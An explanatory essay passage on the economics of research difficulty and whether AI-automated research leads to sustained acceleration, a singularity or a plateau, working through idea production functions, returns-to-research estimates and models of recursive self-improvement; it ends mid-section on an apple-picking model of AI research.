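# Cheap AI Research Labour and Rising Research Difficulty: Plateau or Acceleration

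## How research difficulty and cheap AI labour are measured

Most long-run economic growth comes from ideas found through research, such as better drugs, faster chips, hardier crops and more efficient software. Rich countries employ many times as many researchers as they did in the mid-twentieth century, yet their productivity grows no faster. This suggests that each advance takes more research effort than the last.

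AI counteracts the rising difficulty of research by doing a growing share of its cognitive labour, meaning the thinking work but not the experiments, equipment and materials that research also needs. A laboratory can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, and the cost of a given amount of AI work keeps falling. Some people expect this to overcome that difficulty. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of AI agents could be building near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of getting started. Other writers expect a burst of progress that fades, or a rise so gradual that it looks much like the past. Much of the disagreement is about a few quantities that growth economists defined long before they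 considered AI.

### The idea production function

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tied research effort to progress in 1995 with an equation that his colleagues have used ever since, the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy it usually means total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour, machines and buildings. For a single technology it might be the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre of corn. dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, most often a count of researchers, and δ is a constant that only sets the units.

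The exponent λ accounts for crowding, since two teams may chase the same result and doubling the number of researchers may therefore less than double the pace of research. Doubling the researchers doubles the pace if λ = 1, but raises it to only about 1.4 times the original if λ = 0.5. λ is usually called the duplication penalty, although a lower λ means a heavier penalty.

The exponent β measures research difficulty. It is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into a growth rate, g:

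g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β is zero, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a fixed team raises technology by the same percentage every year, as in Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A then cuts the growth a given team can achieve by a factor of 2^β, to half if β = 1 and to an eighth if β = 3.

A positive β means that the same percentage improvement takes more research than it used to. Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that when β is between zero and one, past discoveries still make researchers better at producing new ones in absolute terms, but not by enough to sustain the same percentage improvement. An improvement of fixed absolute size takes more work than it used to only when β is above one.

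### Steady growth, and growth without more researchers

Now let research effort grow at a steady rate n, as it would if a fixed share of a growing population worked in research. R^λ then grows at rate λn and pushes g up. A^β grows at rate βg and drags g down. Growth settles where the two cancel, at λn = βg, or

g = λn/β

Progress slows if growth starts above this rate, because A^β then grows faster than R^λ, and speeds up if growth starts below it. Economists call the ratio λ/β the return to research and write it as r. Along a steady path, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces r doublings of technology, and the steady growth rate is r times n.

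Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because progress comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Total population matters because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers can use the same spreadsheet program, for example, but each needs a separate computer.

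Jones finds that the combined number of research jobs in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), China and Russia grew by 3.0% a year between 2003 and 2018. With λ = 1 and β = 3, that would sustain technological growth of 1% a year. But research jobs can't outgrow the population indefinitely, because the share of people doing research must level off below 100%. With r at one third and a labour force growing by 1% a year, Jones calculates that living standards would grow by about 0.3% a year in the long run, compared with the roughly 2% Americans have been used to.

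Better policy does not raise the long-run growth rate in this theory. If a government doubled the share of its people in research, growth would jump and then fall back to λn/β. Technology would end up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been, or about 26% higher if r is one third. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a model in the same tradition, in which saving, research efficiency and the share of resources in R&D affect the level of output and the path to it, while sustained growth depends on population growth and the exponents of idea production.

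What if the number of researchers stops growing altogether? The formula then gives a steady growth rate of zero, which sounds like a halt. It isn't one. Solving the equation for constant R gives

A^β = A₀^β + β δ R^λ t

where A₀ is the starting level and t is time. Technology keeps climbing without limit, but in proportion to a power of time and no longer exponentially, and the growth rate falls along the curve g₀/(1 + βg₀t). Take an economy that starts at 2% a year with β = 3. Constant effort takes it down to 1% after about 17 years and to 0.5% after 50. The researchers are as numerous and as able as before, and each year they add a smaller percentage.

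Technology has a true ceiling only if research effort shrinks. Jones finds that if the population falls at a constant rate forever, technology approaches a finite level. He calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome.

### How much harder ideas have become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt to measure β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. For the whole American economy, they calculate this number by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, so that a rise in salaries isn't counted as a rise in research effort.

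When λ = 1, research productivity, defined as growth per researcher, equals δA^(−β). So β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of A, and it is zero if productivity holds steady as technology advances.

Bloom and colleagues' most famous case is computer chips. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, growing a steady 35% a year. Their study finds that doubling chip density now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β had been zero, 18 times the researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, but the growth rate stayed the same.

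Dividing the number of doublings in researchers by the number of doublings in chip density gives a rough value of β. Chip density doubled about twenty times over those decades, and an 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings. The result is about 0.2, which is the value Jones reports for chips.

Returns to research are much lower for the economy as a whole. American productivity growth has stayed flat or declined since the 1930s while research effort has risen more than twentyfold, so growth per researcher has fallen by at least that much. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the same data for 1948 to 2014 and puts average productivity growth at 1.41% a year and growth in research inputs at 5.15%. Productivity therefore doubled about 1.3 times while research inputs doubled about 4.8 times, and the ratio of the two gives an r of roughly 0.27.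 Bloom and colleagues' published figure for β, reached by a slightly different method, is about 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. They also find a positive β in nearly every other case they study, with values around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans.

The β estimate of 3.1 depends on setting λ to one. American research effort and productivity both rose fairly smoothly over the period, with a correlation of 0.974, so the data can determine the ratio of the exponents, r, but not each exponent separately. Erdil and colleagues estimate that 67 years of observations carry about as much information for distinguishing λ from β as three independent observations would. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply a β of about 1.55 and the same r. The estimate of r is therefore more reliable than that of either exponent, though critics doubt that these counts of researchers capture the effort behind productivity.

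The values of r for chips and for the whole economy can't be compared directly, because β depends on how one measures A. Chip research has an r of 5, some fifteen times the value for research in general, but that doesn't mean it is fifteen times as fertile. If chips are measured by the square root of their density instead, β doubles to 0.4 and r halves, though nothing about the research has changed. Doubling transistor density is also a much smaller change than doubling everything a nation gets from its workers and machines. To apply an estimate of r to the future of AI, one also needs to know how much new research effort a doubling of that technology brings.

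Historically, better chips did very little to expand the research force working on chips. Chip density rose nearly a million-fold, and faster computers no doubt helped the engineers, but the research force grew 18-fold because companies such as Intel and Samsung hired people.

### AI labour as research effort

R grows slowly as long as it counts only people. Jones concludes that better researchers can't substitute for more researchers for long. Twenty years of education makes someone a more productive researcher than no education does, but the next generation gets the same boost from the same twenty years, so the gain doesn't compound. Only one or two people in every thousand worldwide work in research, so drawing in more people could raise growth for decades, but it wouldn't change the long-run limit.

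When AI does the research, R is measured in effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software they run. Factories can make more chips if someone pays for them. Software that needs half the calculations for the same work lets every existing chip do twice as much. Erdil and colleagues track this kind of gain in Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have repeatedly cut the computation it needs to reach a given playing strength since 2013. A trained AI system is also a nonrival idea that any number of chips can run, whereas each new human researcher needs a long education.

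As an economy grows, wages rise, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can afford fewer researchers each year. If the price of AI labour halves every year, the same budget buys twice as much AI labour as the year before. By contrast, the number of human researchers has grown by a few per cent a year.

What this does to progress depends on how R rises. Imagine first a single jump. AI multiplies research effort by ten, and afterwards effort grows at its old rate. Take λ = 1, β = 3 and an economy that was growing steadily at 1% a year. Growth leaps to 10%. It then starts to fall, because technology is racing ahead and ideas are getting harder to find at the same headlong pace. Jones gives a formula for the time an economy needs to get halfway back to its steady rate:

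t½ = (1/βg*) ln((g₀ + g*)/g₀)

Here g₀ is growth just after the jump and g* is the steady rate. With these numbers, growth takes a little over three years to fall halfway back to the steady rate. Technology ends up about 2.15 times (10^(1/3)) as high as it would have been, and then grows at 1% again. This is a plateau, meaning that progress returns to its earlier pace or below after a burst, though technology keeps its gains and may go on advancing. How long the burst lasts depends heavily on β. With β at 0.2 and the same starting and steady rates, getting halfway back takes about 48 years, and people living through it might reasonably doubt that a plateau was coming.

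Suppose that effective compute keeps growing at 30% a year and supplies essentially all of R. The steady rate λn/β then rises from 1% to 10%. An economy starting at 1% would get halfway there in about eight years, and its growth rate would eventually level off near 10% for as long as effective compute kept growing at 30%. This is far faster than any rich country has grown, but sustaining it requires an outside source of growth in effective compute.

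The remaining possibility is that the push comes from progress itself. Better technology produces more or better AI labour, which improves technology further. This feedback loop makes the equation behave quite differently.

All of this assumes that AI labour can replace everything researchers do. If AI systems can't do some essential part of the work, R does not rise in step with effective compute, however cheap the chips become.

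### A staircase with steps that get harder

The economist Matt Clancy (2026) illustrates the feedback without calculus in *What if we could automate invention?*, a light revision of a 2022 post. He measures technology on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can harness, and divides the scale into steps, each a tenfold increase in energy. He then makes deliberately unrealistic assumptions: everyone in the world is an inventor, the population grows by 0.7% a year and so doubles every century, and each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the one before.

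When people do the inventing, civilisation climbs one step per century indefinitely, because the work required and the workforce both double from one step to the next. If population growth rose to 1.4% a year, the pace would rise to two steps per century. If the population stopped growing, the steps would take 100 years, then 200, then 400. Steady growth therefore needs a growing workforce, as the formula λn/β implies.

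Clancy then supposes that robots do all the inventing. The latest technology has little effect on how many children people have, but a richer economy can build more robots. Suppose each technological step allows ten times as many robots. The next step is twice as hard but has ten times the inventors, so it takes a fifth of the time. If the first step takes a century, the following ones take 20 years, 4 years and less than one year.

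The tenfold figure is arbitrary, and Clancy varies it. At fourfold, the climb still accelerates, but less sharply. Below twofold, it slows, even though the robots keep multiplying. The table applies his rule to four cases.

| Inventors multiply at each step by | Years taken by the first four steps | r | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100, 133, 178, 237 | 0.6 | slows |
| 2 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 1 | constant |
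| 4 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | 2 | accelerates |
| 10 | 100, 20, 4, 0.8 | 3.3 | accelerates sharply |

In the first row, the number of inventors grows by half at every step. This is a feedback loop, because better technology enlarges the research force, which improves technology further. Progress still slows, because research effort grows by a factor of 1.5 while difficulty grows by a factor of 2. Progress accelerates only if each advance increases research effort by a larger factor than it increases difficulty. The break-even point is where the two factors are equal.

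The r in the table is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of inventor-years, where technology is measured by the number of inventors it can support. In the tenfold case, doubling inventor-years raises technology tenfold, so r is about 3.3 (the number of doublings in a tenfold rise). When inventors only double at each step, doubling inventor-years doubles technology, so r is exactly one and the pace is constant.

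The idea production function gives the same threshold. Let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and let A stand for the efficiency of the AI software. Effective compute then rises in proportion to A, so R = cA for some constant c, and the growth rate becomes

g = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The sign of the last exponent determines how growth changes as A rises. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, so that r is above one, and slows if r is below one. If r equals one, A drops out and growth continues at a constant rate. Clancy assumes that inventors never duplicate each other's work, which amounts to setting λ at one. With λ at 0.5, the number of inventors would have to quadruple at each step to keep the pace constant.

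When r is above one, growth is self-sustaining in its acceleration, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising even when nobody adds researchers or chips from outside. An economy that goes from 1% growth to 10% and stays there has sped up greatly, but it does not meet this definition because its growth rate has stopped rising.

The estimate of r for the whole economy, about 0.32, is well below the break-even threshold of one. That doesn't settle the question for AI, partly because r for AI software may be quite different and estimates of it are disputed. The threshold of one also assumes a fixed stock of chips. An economy can spend part of its growing output on more chips, power stations and factories, which adds a second feedback loop. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth in such an economy explodes when r plus d exceeds one, where d measures the returns to scale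 on all the other inputs that the economy can accumulate. With r at 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68. An r too low for runaway growth in software alone can therefore still allow it in an economy where machines do nearly all the work and build more machines.

An accelerating staircase can have unlimited steps and still finish in a limited time. In the tenfold case, the steps take 100, 20, 4 and 0.8 years and so on, and the total never exceeds 125 years. Economists call such growth singular, meaning that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Once Clancy's robots had built a civilisation that uses all the sunlight reaching its planet, they would need less than three more months to harness the whole galaxy. Light takes some hundred thousand years to cross the galaxy, so the equation clearly no longer describes reality by then. Jones considers another limit, a best possible idea beyond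 which technology cannot improve. Accelerating research would reach that idea in finite time, after which machines could still build more machines but could not improve them.

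## The case for sustained acceleration

People who expect research to keep speeding up mostly accept that ideas get harder to find, but they dispute that this must slow progress once AI does the research. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips and software. Research improves both, so each advance adds to the workforce that makes the next one.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), uses Moore's Law to show how much faster a research force of AIs could grow than one of humans. Chipmakers took about four decades to expand their research force 18-fold. A company with AI systems capable of research could run about twenty times as many of them within hours by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. The report also estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, enough for an 18-fold increase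 in little more than a year. That rate combines better chips (1.5 times a year), more spending on chips (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Without the extra spending, the 18-fold increase would take about two years, roughly a twentieth of the time chipmakers took.

As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison covers only cognitive labour, and artificial researchers must still run experiments and collect data. It also doesn't show that acceleration would be sustained, because a single jump in research effort produces a burst of progress that fades into a plateau unless the resulting advances keep expanding the research workforce.

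### What Good's argument leaves out

The idea of a self-improving machine goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagines a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would never need to invent anything else.

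Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Suppose each machine designs a successor that does twice as much research per year, but designing the next successor takes four times as much work. Every machine can design a better one, just as Good requires. Yet if the first successor takes a year, the following ones take two years, four years and eight years. Improvement never stops, but it keeps getting slower. Good shows a feedback loop, but whether it explodes depends on how fast the difficulty rises.

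When AI does all the research into its own software on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates only if r exceeds one, the same threshold as on Clancy's staircase. Research effort is R = C × A, where C is the stock of chips and A the efficiency of the software, and the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

More efficient AI software supplies more AI researchers, who improve the software further. In the equation for how fast software efficiency, A, improves, this feedback raises the exponent of A from 1 − β to 1 − β + λ. Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to additional research labour, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as A rises. Growth accelerates when the exponent is above one, so λ has to exceed β.

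Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 2, r is only one half and each doubling takes twice as long as the last, as with the machines that arrive after one, two, four and eight years. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling would take about 70% as long as the last.

Solving the equation gives the growth rate at any time t:

g = g₀/(1 − (λ−β)g₀t)

This has the same form as the curve for a constant number of human researchers, g₀/(1 + βg₀t), but with λ − β in place of −β. When λ is larger than β, the denominator shrinks to zero and the growth rate goes to infinity in finite time.

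Small differences in β matter a great deal. Suppose AI takes over software research when efficiency is tripling each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use. If λ = 1 and β = 0.8 (r = 1.25), efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in about four and a half years. If β is instead 1.25 (r = 0.8), the growth rate halves in a little over three and a half years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an early version of the argument from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI supplies all the labour behind Moore's Law. When computing speed doubles, the digital researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next three take one year, six months and three months, and the infinite series ends after four years.

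Solomonoff's sequence assumes that chip research never gets harder (β = 0). Using the measured value for chips, about 0.2, makes little difference. Each doubling would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the series would end after about 4.7 years. The real chip industry is slowed far more by having a research force that does not double with each generation of chips.

In the software equation, A measures how efficiently AI can do a given piece of work. Nothing in the equation makes AI more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AIs doing research could also make their successors smarter. But the result could be too high, because it assumes that AI does all the research, and any work that still needs people weakens the feedback loop.

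An r below one doesn't make the loop worthless. If the stock of chips grows at a steady rate n, software efficiency settles at a growth rate of

g = n × r/(1 − r)

With an r of 0.8 and the number of chips growing by 10% a year, software efficiency would grow by 40% a year. This growth would depend on people continuing to add chips, but the feedback loop would make it four times as fast as the growth in chips.

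Oded Galor's *The Third Great Transition* (2026) also allows for both higher steady growth and perpetual acceleration. It addresses the objection that AI has advanced quickly while productivity growth has barely changed. Galor argues that diminishing returns can keep AI capability and general technology growing at the same rate, so productivity growth looks stable even as AI capability rises towards a threshold at which AI can innovate autonomously. Past that threshold, the economy moves to one of the two faster growth paths.

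If Galor is right, steady productivity figures are poor evidence against a coming acceleration and no evidence for one, because an economy would produce the same figures whether or not a threshold for acceleration lay ahead. Forecasters would need to track AI's contribution to research directly.

### How much automation an explosion needs

Real automation is gradual, whereas the argument so far has assumed that AI does either all the research or none of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for at least two hundred years, from the spinning jenny to computer chips. On that view, the useful question is how much of the work machines must do before growth accelerates.

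In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network of fields that help one another. Better chips speed up software research, for example, and more efficient software speeds up chip research. A second feedback loop runs through the wider economy, where higher output pays for further research. In their model, growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the two loops together overcome the rising difficulty of research.

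Growth explodes if AI automates a surprisingly small share of work: about 13% everywhere, 17% of software and chip research, or 20% of chip research alone.

The 20% figure is the easiest to check. Chip density rose roughly a million-fold under Moore's Law, while the research force grew 18-fold. If the industry had never hired another engineer, but AI had done 20% of the research and AI labour had grown in step with chip density, research effort would have grown about 16-fold (a million raised to the power 0.2). This is close to the increase the industry achieved by hiring. At a 20% share, better chips therefore supply about enough extra research to sustain Moore's Law, and at any higher share progress accelerates.

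In this calculation, a 20% share means 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2%. The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one, so extra AI labour on the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of people on the rest.

A simplified version of the network reproduces the other two thresholds. AI labour depends on the number of chips, the work each chip can do and the efficiency of the software. Its growth rate, x, is the sum of their growth rates.

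- **Software.** If AI does a share f_S of software research, research effort grows at f_S × x. Software efficiency then grows at r_S × f_S × x, by the same reasoning that gave λn/β for human researchers.
- **Chips.** In the same way, the performance of each chip grows at r_H × f_H × x.
- **General technology.** Research in the rest of the economy raises productivity at r_A × f_A × x. Higher productivity also pays for more machines, which raise output again. If machines and buildings earn a third of national income, the total effect on output is 1.5 times the rise in productivity.
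- **Ordinary production.** If AI does a share f_Y of the work in factories and offices, more AI labour raises output directly, at f_Y × x.

Suppose the economy spends a fixed share of its output on chips, so that their number grows as fast as output. Growth of x in AI labour then leads to further growth of x multiplied by

f_S r_S + f_H r_H + 1.5 f_A r_A + f_Y

If this sum is above one, growth in AI labour causes an even larger amount of further growth in AI labour, so growth accelerates. Below one, the loops only amplify growth caused by something outside them.

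In the long-run record, r is 5 for chips and about 0.32 for the whole economy. For software, an r of 1 fits the 17% threshold. The table shows how much each loop contributes in the three threshold cases. Its last column covers Davidson and colleagues' simulation of AI doing all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere.

| Work that AI does | Strength if fully automated | 13.4% everywhere | 16.7% of software and chip research | 20% of chip research | All software research, 5% elsewhere |
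|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary production | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 7.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.32 |

Chips account for most of the effect. Halving the r for chips raises the 17% threshold to 29%, while halving the r for software raises it only to 18%. Halving the r for chips also raises the threshold for chip research alone from 20% to 40%.

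The value of r for chips could well be lower than 5, because that figure describes transistor density, while the loop depends on AI labour. Genewein and colleagues warn that chips may come to spend most of their time moving data between memory and processors, so that extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If AI labour grew only with the square root of density, r for the chip loop would be 2.5.

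The row for ordinary production shows why economists also pay attention to that loop. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy that fully automates production, so machines can make copies of themselves. In the simplified network, full automation of production brings the sum to one without any automated research. Growth is then exponential, and automating even a little research makes it accelerate.

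Acceleration becomes possible once automation passes these low thresholds, but it can still be slow, depending on how far automation goes beyond them. Suppose AI does 25% of chip research, above the 20% threshold, and progress starts at the historical 35% a year. The growth rate would take almost thirty years to double, and in the equation it would become infinite after about 57 years. At 40% automation, it would become infinite after about 14 years.

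### A singularity within six years

The simulation by Davidson and colleagues goes well beyond the threshold in one field. They calibrate it to recent trends in AI progress and assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes singular within six years. Because the automation is assumed, the result isn't a forecast of when AI will be able to take over software research.

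With an r of exactly one, fully automated software research alone would produce steady exponential growth, on the borderline of acceleration. The 5% automation elsewhere adds about 0.32 in the simplified network, which raises the sum above one. Growth would then accelerate as long as r for software was above about 0.68. An r slightly below one for software therefore doesn't rule out an explosion by itself, because the other loops may make up the difference.

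These contributions depend on the baseline assumption that research has no weak links, so the people doing the tasks AI can't do never become an absolute limit. With 5% of chip research automated, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by about 41%, and a billionfold increase nearly triples it. It is hard to picture what a billion times as much labour on 5% of the tasks would do in a chip factory. But Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

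### The time around the loop

The equations behind these explosions also assume that an improvement in AI immediately raises research effort, which immediately raises the pace of improvement. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to its successor.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip around the loop takes, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease. He argues that this time largely determines whether singular growth is possible.

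To see how much the delay matters, suppose that λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r = 2, and that software efficiency starts growing at 100% a year. If the feedback is instantaneous, efficiency reaches infinity after two years. If the improvements from each year's research instead take effect only at the end of the year, efficiency is 2 times its starting level after one year, 4.8 times after two, 15 times after three, 76 times after four and about 740 times after five. The yearly percentage gain keeps rising, but efficiency remains finite on every date.

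Larger improvements can't produce singular growth, which requires infinitely many trips in a finite time. If each trip takes a year, only five fit into five years, and five finite improvements add up to a finite total.

Ord proves that growth in such a process is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generation times of one year, six months, three months and so on, halving each time, meet the first condition because they add up to two years. Generation times of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on fail it because they shrink towards zero so slowly that their total grows without limit.

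The condition on improvements is much easier to meet. It holds if every trip adds the same amount, and even if the amounts shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. Solomonoff's chip researchers reach infinite speed in four years because each doubling of speed halves the length of the next trip.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to come arbitrarily close to zero. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, might take decades to design. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the fastest improvement loops affect only a small part of the system, and Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes.

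This is a problem for the network of research fields, because the loop that contributes most to the low thresholds is also one of the slowest. Chip research has by far the highest r, but a new chip has to be manufactured before anyone can run AI on it. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that there is a limit to how much the manufacture of better chips can speed up. At the historical pace, chip density doubles only about three times in six years. The simulation depends less on chips than the 13% and 20% thresholds do, but most of the effect of the 5% automation elsewhere still comes from chips.

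Ord considers a different sequence more plausible, in which progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and the growth rate climbs. Once generation times can shrink no further, progress continues at a much faster but constant exponential rate, until it approaches some limit and levels off. The limit could be the best possible software for a given kind of chip, a shortage of suitable training data, or some flaw in the first system, and it might lie far below the limits of intelligence.

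This sequence assumes that each trip around the loop brings roughly the same percentage improvement. If r stays above one, the idea production function implies a larger percentage gain on each trip than on the one before, even when the generation time is fixed, as in the example that reached 740. A minimum generation time therefore rules out singular growth but not self-sustaining acceleration. The growth rate will stop rising only if research also becomes harder or some other limit takes effect.

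In the standard equation, by contrast, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity, so the two are easily confused. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, the growth rate would rise forever, but the measure would not become infinite on any date. Similarly, an r above one over a few years is limited evidence about later years, because r may change as the technology advances. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since these show how much room for acceleration remains.

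The core of the case survives this objection. Progress still accelerates if r is above one, and the loops through chips and the wider economy still lower the r that software needs for acceleration. The six-year singularity is less secure, because its date comes from a model in which growth can become infinite. Ord points out that fast progress can be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made its own development ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as ten years at the human pace.

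## The case for a burst followed by a plateau

Research at ten times the old pace is hard to sustain if every advance makes the next one harder. People who expect a plateau think that AI will quickly make the discoveries within its reach, and that growth will then fall back to roughly its old rate. They doubt that research effort will keep growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, though they can accept that AI can do research and that better AI will do more of it.

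### A single tenfold jump

The simplest case is a one-off jump in research effort with no feedback loop. This example uses the American figure of β = 3.1, with λ = 1 and technology growing by a steady 1% a year. AI permanently multiplies research effort by ten, and effort then keeps growing at its old rate of 3.1% a year. The figures are only illustrative. A real increase would probably take several years, and nobody knows how large it would be.

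Growth rises to 10% at once and then follows the curve

g = g* / (1 − (1 − g*/g₀) e^(−βg*t))

where g₀ is the 10% just after the jump, g* is the steady rate of 1% and t is the number of years since the jump.

| Years after the jump | Growth rate | Technology, relative to no jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.9% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| Long run | 1% | 2.1 |

The eventual gain is a factor of 10^(1/3.1), or about 2.1, which equals about 74 years of progress at the old pace. Holding growth at 10% would take another tenfold increase in effort every seven or eight years. A thousandfold increase would raise technology about ninefold, but growth would still return to 1%.

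The height of the burst is less certain than the eventual gain, because the historical data determine r but not λ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.55, r is the same and technology still ends up 2.1 times as high, but growth peaks at only 3.2% and is still 2.4% after ten years.

### Feedback with r below one

The calculation so far assumes that better technology does not enlarge the research force. Suppose instead that each 1% gain in technology adds 1% to research effort, as it does when AI does all the research into its own software. With an r of 0.32, the same tenfold jump in research effort first raises technology by a factor of 2.1. Research effort then rises by another factor of 2.1, which raises technology by a further 27%. That gain leads to another of 8%, and the next is about 2.5%. Together, all the rounds raise technology about threefold.

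In general, multiplying research effort by m raises technology by a factor of m^r without the loop. With the loop, the factor is

m^(r + r² + r³ + …) = m^(r/(1−r))

If r is below one, the sum in the exponent is finite, so the loop enlarges the burst but can't sustain it.

| r | Gain from a tenfold jump, without the loop | Gain with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2.1 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
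| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 10,000 times |

Growth comes back down even when the gain is ten-thousandfold. With λ = 1, an r of 0.8 and a stock of chips growing by 10% a year, growth is ten times its steady rate just after the jump, three times after three years, and one and a half times after ten. If the stock of chips stops growing, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last, an outcome that *the ai explosion might never happen* calls a "software fizzle". Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

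AI research was probably still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in mid-2026, judging by a rough calculation from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They put r for AI software at about one, but they don't assume that AI does all the research, so they also estimate how much improvements in AI add to research effort. They measure AI capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the index makes AI research about 15% more productive.

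For comparison, engineers at Anthropic reported that the company's AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in early 2025, so the gain comes to about 9% per point. People probably exaggerate such gains when they report their own. But an average over the whole period may understate the effect of the latest point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They don't rule out that AI research will cross the threshold soon.

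### Growth spurts

Even a loop strong enough to accelerate may not stay that strong. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends on its own.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which takes half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total cost from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5. However good AI gets at this work, it can never do more than halve the cost of training. In symbols, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of the two processes through

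1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where AI improves only A₂.

The feedback loop weakens over time. At the start, a 1% improvement in the process AI can help with raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, another 1% raises it by only 0.09%, and after the hundredfold improvement by 0.01%. AI may still be making rapid progress on its own part, but that progress does little to improve the next AI system. The spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Weak links in research, the tasks AI does poorly or not at all, can stall the loop in a similar way.

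A burst can also end because the thing being improved approaches a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a core calculation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

Proponents of this view expect the biggest spurts where ideas can be tested quickly and cheaply. An engineer or AI agent can find out in minutes whether a change makes a trained model cheaper to run, but testing whether a new model architecture works better at full scale may take an expensive training run.

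### Picking the low apples

The same thing can happen within a single research problem if AI finds the easier improvements and misses the harder ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such a problem to an apple tree. A robot picks cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person can reach every apple.

Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach. A laboratory spends x_H on people and x_A on AI agents, and s_H and s_A are the rates at which that money finds apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

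h e^(−s_H x_H − s_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−s_H x_H)

The term that begins with h is the number of easy discoveries, which both people and agents make. The rest is the number of hard discoveries, which spending on agents does not affect.

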